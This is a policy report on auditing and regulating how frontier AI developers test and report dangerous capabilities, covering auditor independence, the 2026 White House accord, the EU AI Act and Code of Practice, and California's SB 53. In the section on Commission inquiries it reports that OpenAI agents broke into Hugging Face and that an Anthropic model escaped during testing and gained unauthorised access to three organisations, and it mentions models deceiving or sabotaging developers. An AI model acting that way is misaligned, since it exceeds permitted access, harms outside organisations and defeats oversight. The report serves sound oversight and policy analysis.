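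Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators receive any further information they request, unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. If a developer refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion from the refusal. In the invented example, if the developer withheld its computing records, the auditor should at least report that it could not confirm the number of attempts.

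Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Companies can reduce these risks with temporary accounts, supervised rooms and limits on what evaluators take away. Much of the work of auditing how tests were conducted also requires less dangerous material than running them. An auditor can count attempts and check dates without reading the attack code or using a helpful-only model, but would need some of the sensitive content to judge the quality of the elicitation.

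### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers usually choose their own outside evaluators and sometimes pay them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 safety reports and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' reports, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. These figures depend on what evaluators and their funders disclose, so there may be other financial ties.

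According to Brundage and colleagues, letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They cite AEF-1 in support of the rule that payment must not depend on the findings, but consider this insufficient because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues would go further:

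- The lead auditor would own no shares directly in the company, and everyone else on the audit would disclose any they held.
- People moving between the company and the auditor, in either direction, would have to wait first.
- The auditor would keep its audits separate from any consulting work.
- No single client would provide a large share of the auditor's income.

The last rule could be hard to follow in such a small industry. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point at which a client threatens its independence. If an auditor's only clients were six AI companies paying equal fees, each would provide about 17% of its fees, and it would need at least seven clients to get below 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors may need to find clients elsewhere.

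At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the auditors and pay them from it. This would weaken the auditors' incentive to please a particular client, though the body would also need to be independent of the companies.

Other funding sources create different pressures. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources funded outside evaluation. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI risk. Government staff can also face political pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the US government's centre for AI safety, an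 independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office, and the request raised concerns about their independence.

An auditor with no financial or political ties may not exist. A commissioner should at least require auditors to disclose their ties, so that readers can take them into account.

### What the auditor may publish and conclude

A confidential audit may help the developer improve, but it is of little use to readers of the safety report. Evaluators who follow AEF-1 disclose who they are, the scope of their work, the limits on their access and any restrictions on publication. These disclosures show readers how much the developer controlled, even when the findings are secret.

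Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would accept a published summary written by the company, if the auditor confirmed that it was fair. The full report would go to the company's board and relevant executives, and sometimes to regulators.

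*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a similar division for private bodies that would assess AI companies under an official overseer. The company and the overseer would both receive the full findings, including confidential details. The public would get a standardized statement of the evaluation's limits, overall result and weaknesses. This is a considerable advantage because the overseer, and not only the company, could compare the public statement with the full findings.

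The wording of the conclusion matters as much as the right to publish it. Brundage and colleagues give an example for AAL-1 in which the auditor "found no evidence" that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An auditor could truthfully write something similar about selective reporting after looking at almost nothing. Here are three conclusions that an auditor might reach about the invented developer's test:

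| Conclusion | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| "We found no evidence that the developer omitted results." | Little, unless the auditor says where it looked |
| "We compared all the test logs with the computing records and accounted for every attempt." | The published count is probably complete |
| "The developer made 260 attempts and published 200. Three of the others succeeded." | The safety report is misleading, and by how much |

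Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope and exclusions, its assurance level, its conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind them, and its recommendations. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when something important changes, such as the model or its safeguards. Findings about the developer's conduct, such as the fact that it made 260 attempts, remain true even after the model has changed so much that the results are no longer useful for judging its risks.

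### How far developers should have to open up

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) favours third-party assessments tailored to the question at hand. Its technical report describes how member companies use these "fit-for-purpose" assessments, where appropriate, to complement their internal ones. The Forum says outsiders can help confirm safety claims, add independence and supply missing expertise.

This flexibility makes sense, since a $1 million audit of a test that nobody relied on would waste money. But a developer that decides alone what is appropriate could commission a narrow test of the model and never let anyone examine the developer's internal testing.

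Brundage and colleagues want common standards and much deeper access for auditors, partly so that companies can't shop around for a lenient one. They also propose a body that would oversee the auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It would be modelled on the board that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that could gain from more demand for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, while others work at universities and think tanks.

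Some critics doubt that such evaluators can be a real check on the companies. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, written from the perspective of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies and that their work moves the burden of proof away from those companies. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of the science.

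The objection about the burden of proof is serious for outside tests of a model. If evaluators have a week to find a danger and the company may release the model when they don't, a weak evaluation helps the company. In an audit of the developer's conduct, the commissioner can put the burden on the developer. If the developer says it made 200 attempts but can't produce the records, the auditor can report the claim as unsupported. This would give an honest auditor a clear basis for criticism even when evidence is missing, though it wouldn't fix the problem of an auditor captured by the developer.

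### Whether companies act on outside findings

An audit is also of limited use if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence of what happened after outside evaluations. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

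Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly connected to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding action in only one case.

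These figures don't show that companies ignored 86% of the findings, because a company may fix a problem quietly or announce a new safeguard without crediting the people who prompted it. The researchers also had to judge which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate. One of them, Stephen Casper, co-wrote the papers on assurance levels, access levels and embedded assessments, so the study isn't entirely separate from the case for deeper scrutiny. Still, outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted, which is itself a problem.

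The study covers findings about AI systems, and companies may respond differently to findings about their own conduct. A false count of attempts is much easier to correct than a dangerous model, and anyone can see whether the company has corrected its safety report. Anthropic, for example, revised parts of its sabotage report after METR's questions in 2025. The changes made the report more accurate, though they would not count as a safety measure under the study's definition.

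The commissioner can require in advance that the developer respond to the audit's findings. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want the developer to make a senior employee accountable for dealing with the findings, publish which recommendations it will adopt, and report on its progress. They also want serious unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body. Under the proposal for independent verification organisations, the company would document its corrections and the evaluator would test again, including for new problems caused by the corrections. For an audit of conduct, the equivalent would be to check the corrected safety report against the same logs.

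### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, promised to hire outside auditors in an accord they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Duball gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to introduce "robust internal controls" and to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, though its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. A 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring large developers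 to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies agreed with the government in December:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
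| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls the auditors will assess. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but could also end up checking the company against rules it wrote to be easy to meet. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

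A December 4 Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, did not name any auditors. If all six companies use the same small group of evaluators, those evaluators may struggle to find enough staff and to avoid depending on a few clients.

The published commitments don't mention how companies conduct or report their dangerous capability evaluations. The White House describes the controls mainly as monitoring whether models are aligned and stopping them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, but Duball reports that the accord also calls for controls that monitor models' capabilities. An auditor could hardly judge whether those controls work without looking at how the company tests its models. Whether the auditor examines the evaluation logs will depend on the contract, so each company should publish at least the scope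 of its audit and say whether the audit covers the tests behind its release decisions.

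## Reporting evaluation conduct to regulators in the European Union and California

An auditor sees only what its contract with the developer allows, but a regulator can demand information by law. The European Union and California both regulate the most capable AI models. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice send a regulator a long confidential report on how they tested each model. In California, large developers publish a summary of their risk assessments, and the law forbids them to mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

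### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

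Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. As part of this evaluation, developers must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

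Developers must also keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *Obligations on GPAI providers* that this documentation must cover the testing process and results. Under Annex XI of the Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must also describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including its criteria, metrics and how it identified the limits of its methods. Where applicable, it must also describe its arrangements for adversarial testing and any further training of the model.

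None of these provisions specifically mentions the number of attempts, the hours of elicitation or the checkpoint tested. The Commission could reasonably argue that a detailed description should include them, but a developer could argue that it need not. The Act also doesn't require the developer to publish any of this testing documentation.

These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models on the market before the duties took effect, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI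 Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers and has four main powers:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. Before requesting access, it can question the developer about its internal testing.
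- Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fines apply to intentional and negligent violations, including incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. A developer could therefore be fined for forgetting to mention 60 attempts.

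The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out what access the Commission can require for its own evaluations. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, and for the ability to change the system while testing it. Its access can match or exceed that of the developer's employees. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

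This is far more access than most outside evaluators have received, but it covers only the model. To get evaluation logs, the Commission would have to use its power to request information.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run evaluations. In judging their independence, it considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with an AI developer during at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but a strict approach could rule out many of the people who know most about testing these models, since they gained that experience by working with developers.

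### The voluntary code and its Model Report

The Act leaves most of the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025). Independent experts led the drafting of the code, which has a chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

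Developers don't have to follow the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they can demonstrate compliance with the law through "alternative adequate means" instead. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance, and breaking a commitment in it isn't automatically illegal. But the Commission can use the Code to check whether a signatory has met its legal duties, and takes commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

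Signatories promise to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each new model. Several of its required contents are process claims:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with an account of how staff conducted and scored the tests;
- how they elicited the model's capabilities;
- how scores compare with those of human experts, between versions of the model and between test settings;
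- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model "fully elicited";
- what access and other resources the internal and external evaluators had.

The developer also has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it left, and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The margin should allow for under-elicitation. In the earlier example of a rising budget curve, a developer that measured 13% against a danger threshold of 20% would have to explain why a margin of seven percentage points was enough.

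The requirement to supply all relevant results is the best protection against selective reporting in either jurisdiction. Under the Code, the careless developer in the invented example could not simply leave out the 60 attempts made with a better harness. It might claim that the suspected scoring fault made them irrelevant, but three apparent successes would be hard to call irrelevant to the risk of hacking.

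Signatories can black out parts of the Model Report sent to the AI Office only if national security laws require it. For the public, they have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive details from it. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but it doesn't have to include the elicitation methods or every test result.

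The AI Office should normally receive the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim version must justify the release but doesn't need to include the detailed test results. The Office may therefore first see those results three weeks after customers start using the model.

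### Time, elicitation and outside evaluators under the Code

Appendix 3 of the Code sets standards for the tests themselves. Elicitation should be at least state of the art and match both what relevant attackers could do and how customers are likely to use the model, so a developer can't rely on a basic harness if its customers will have a better one.

The Code doesn't specify how skilled or well funded these attackers are, so the developer has to choose. For the separate purpose of protecting models from theft, the Code describes outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A developer that assumed much weaker attackers when testing a model's hacking abilities would have to explain why.

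Evaluation teams should have enough computing power, staff and engineering support to find refusals and software faults that lower the scores. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. The invented developer's "two weeks of elicitation" is half of that. But the 20 days include designing the test, fixing the software and analysing the results, so even a team that took the full period might have spent only a few days on elicitation.

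Signatories also promise to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if a developer can't find any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

The second exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. A developer that tests its new model badly could therefore get a low score and so avoid the outside test that might have shown the score was wrong. The AI Office should look especially closely at how developers tested models that qualify for this exception.

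After release, signatories should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies here. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. This access could let outsiders repeat tests on helpful-only models.

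The Code also gives the AI Office a way to check one kind of claim about process. The developer can either describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received or arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. The direct route is better because the AI Office can then learn of disagreements, such as when the developer claims that an evaluator had four weeks with the final model but the evaluator remembers five days with an early checkpoint.

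### What five random samples can reveal

The Model Report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If particular attempts matter for understanding a risk, the developer must supply those too. The AI Office can also ask for a larger random sample.

Five samples are quite good at revealing common problems. Suppose 40% of the careless developer's attempts ended in refusals that the scoring software counted as failures. The chance that five random attempts include at least one refusal is

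$$1-0.6^5 \approx 0.92.$$

Rare events are much easier to miss. If the developer drew five attempts from all 260, it would have only about a 6% chance of including any of the three successes, and no chance if it drew them from the published 200. The developer should have supplied the successes separately because they matter for understanding the risk, but this relies on the developer to identify them.

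The Code doesn't say who should choose the samples. A developer could keep drawing samples until it got five harmless ones, and the AI Office would have no way of knowing. The Office could prevent this by first asking for a numbered list of every attempt and then choosing the samples from that list.

Signatories also promise to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. They should record key decisions in their risk assessment as well, but don't have to collect these records in one place until the AI Office asks for them. The Code doesn't clearly require developers to keep the raw log of each attempt for ten years, and without it, an investigator may have only the developer's account of what happened. The Commission generally has five years from a violation to impose a fine, so developers should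 keep the raw logs for at least that long.

### Who must report under California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* was signed in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first American state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. This account follows the law as signed, so anyone preparing a complaint should check for later amendments. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027.

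SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used in later training such as fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The law's main safety duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must follow it. When they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of an ordinary system card. The report must summarise:

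- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- other steps they took to follow their framework.

The developer's original sentence about two weeks of elicitation and 200 failed attempts might well be detailed enough for a summary under SB 53, which doesn't require the developer to name the checkpoint, describe the harness or explain how it counted refusals. The developer must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Stating that "an outside organisation tested the model" might be enough, though the word "extent" suggests that the developer should say what the evaluators did.

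California doesn't require a transparency report for a model that only the company's own staff use. Instead, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. They cover a gap in the European system, which mainly regulates models once they reach the market, but they give the state little evidence for checking the underlying tests.

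### When a true sentence could break Californian law

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own framework. These bans don't apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The careless developer would not have a complete defence just because "failed in all 200 attempts" was literally true. The law also covers misleading statements, and a reader would naturally assume that the developer hadn't seen the model succeed. California would still have to overcome several difficulties.

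It would first have to connect the sentence to catastrophic risk, which SB 53 limits to harm from a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks, it covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, so a test of whether the model can help a human hacker might not count, although a model that can write working attacks could probably also use them on its own.

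The state would then have to show that the omission was material. This should be possible if the developer relied on the test when it released the model, because the missing attempts included the only successes. Good faith would be harder to settle. The developer could point to the suspected scoring fault, and the state could reply that staff had looked for one only in the batch with successes. Internal messages from that week would probably be the most important evidence.

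The duty to follow a published framework may be easier to enforce. It can make a voluntary promise about testing legally binding. If the developer had promised to test a near-final version without safeguards, testing an early checkpoint that often refused would break that promise, whatever the safety report said.

Unfortunately, the law also rewards vague promises. A developer that commits to "appropriate elicitation" takes a smaller legal risk than one that commits to 200 hours of staff time and tests at four token budgets. Developers can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. Readers should therefore compare each new version with the old one to see whether any specific commitments have disappeared.

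### Redactions, whistleblowers and penalties in California

Developers can redact documents they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These rules help someone investigating a redaction, but they don't require developers to keep the evaluation logs behind a report that wasn't detailed enough to need redacting.

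The whistleblower rules may be more useful, because an employee can reveal what the documents omit. They protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

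In the invented example, the engineer who ran the test would probably qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protection. The colleague with the better harness might not if their main job was something else. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report violations to the government. SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists as recipients of protected reports, so an employee who told METR about the missing attempts would not clearly have its protection. This matters because OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute involving METR.

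In California, a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for this penalty. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. A Californian case might still hurt such a company more than the penalty alone would, because the attorney general could make the evidence public in court.

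### The two systems compared by process claim

The table compares what the Code requires signatories to report to the AI Office with what SB 53 requires large developers to publish. The last column lists details that neither expressly requires.

| Process claim | Confidential report to the EU's AI Office | Public report in California | Neither expressly requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Elicitation methods, and the resources evaluators had | No specific duty | Hours that staff actually spent on elicitation |
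| Versions | Versions released or used, and how scores differ between versions | No specific duty | A fingerprint of the tested checkpoint |
| Models without safeguards | Risks with safeguards compared with a fully elicited model | No specific duty | Refusal rates, or a check that removing refusals didn't weaken the model |
| Sample counts | How staff ran and scored the tests, with at least five random samples | No specific duty | The number of attempts as a separate item |
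| Omitted results | All results relevant to systemic risk | A summary of results, which must not be misleading | A list of every run, including excluded ones |

The EU does not specifically require developers to cover any of these five points in their public summaries, and California does not specifically require it in their confidential reports to its Office of Emergency Services. A European regulator could therefore know a great deal about a test that the public in both places knows almost nothing about.

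Reporting the items in the last column would take developers little extra work. Those following the Code should already have most of the information, and the AI Office can request it under Article 91. California's attorney general can subpoena documents in an investigation, but SB 53 doesn't create a routine way for the state to request evaluation logs or test a model.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

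In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

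OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said these safeguards were necessary only when a model combined strong hacking abilities with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI had not shown that the model lacked that autonomy.

Outsiders can judge the first half of this dispute fairly well because it is about how to read a public document. A company that writes an ambiguous rule shouldn't automatically get to choose the reading that suits it, but an honest drafting mistake is different from ignoring a clear commitment.

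The second half is about a negative result. If the safeguards depended on a lack of autonomy, it matters how hard OpenAI tried to draw out autonomous behaviour and how closely its tests resembled long real-world tasks. The Midas Project couldn't determine either from published documents. The attorney general could ask for the test records, which is probably the main advantage of a legal complaint over a critical blog post.

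### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2026, within weeks of gaining new powers, the Commission used them to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Its best-known inquiry concerns two incidents from that summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies over the attacks.

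Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The office then sent formal requests. The answers to these should be more reliable, since Article 101 provides for fines if a developer gives misleading information.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The requests therefore concern not only the break-ins but also at least one part of how companies test their models, external evaluation.

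*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that, by December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been formally found to have broken the law.

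### Whether the AI Act covers internal testing

The investigations may depend on the research exemption in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they reach the market. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the two incidents because they happened during testing.

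People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this view some support, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Code also calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law.

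Article 2(8) also contains an exception for testing "in real world conditions", which remains subject to the Act. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition very well, even one that led to an attack on a real company.

For safety reports, it matters whether the developer later released the model. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate the model, and Annex XI requires them to describe the evaluation. If the exemption covered all testing before release, the Commission could hardly check whether a developer had met these duties when it put the model on the market. It makes more sense to read the exemption narrowly, so that developers can experiment freely before release but must account for the tests they rely on once they release the model.

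The exemption is harder to overcome when a model never reaches the market, because the developer could use it internally for months and argue that European reporting duties never applied. California's law is clearer on this point because it requires reports on internal use, though these contain only summaries.

### Whether regulators can verify what they receive

The AI Office has the legal power to check most process claims, at least for models on the European market. In the invented example, it could check the developer's claims without running the model, by requesting the logs and computing records for every run of the hacking test, along with the checkpoints' fingerprints. The developer would risk a fine if it still claimed to have made only 200 attempts.

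The AI Office might not think to ask for the complete records of a test. A well-written Model Report may give it no reason for suspicion, and it has to supervise many developers. It could select one important negative result from each Model Report and ask for the complete records of that test. If developers didn't know in advance which test it would choose, they would have a reason to keep good records for all of them.

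The AI Office can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. These experts could help judge elicitation, which is much harder to check than the number of attempts. Competent engineers can disagree about whether a harness was good enough, and legal powers can't resolve that disagreement.

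People who work with developers can use the AI Office's secure whistleblower tool to report possible violations. Their reports could help the Office find omissions that leave few records. The Act's provisions on information requests don't expressly provide for staff interviews, so the Office may depend on people coming forward or on the developer agreeing to interviews.

Timing is a more serious weakness. The AI Office doesn't have to approve a model before release, and has little time to examine a Model Report that arrives on release day. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (September 2026) reported a long delay in that access. Much of the delay may have come before August, when the Commission gained the power to compel access under the Act. But even a quick investigation would probably take weeks, and by then many customers may be using the model.

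California's state government has less evidence. The Office of Emergency Services can read the summaries and notice contradictions, but it doesn't receive logs or samples. The attorney general can investigate properly once there is a reason to, such as a whistleblower's report. SB 53 is therefore more useful for punishing false statements that somebody has exposed than for finding them.

The AI Office is still developing its approach to outside evaluation. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a planned system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November, announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded assessments. The workshop's topics include access to internal models and records, what evaluators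 may publish, and how they should mark redactions.

These plans could improve the evidence that reaches the AI Office, but readers of public safety reports may not benefit. EU law protects trade secrets in the information that developers submit, and if the regulator accepts a Model Report without comment, the public cannot tell whether it checked anything. The AI Office could publish a short statement for each major model listing the tests it examined, the kinds of records it saw and whether the developer corrected anything as a result. This would reveal no prompts, weights or attack methods, and readers would at least know which process claims someone outside the company had checked.
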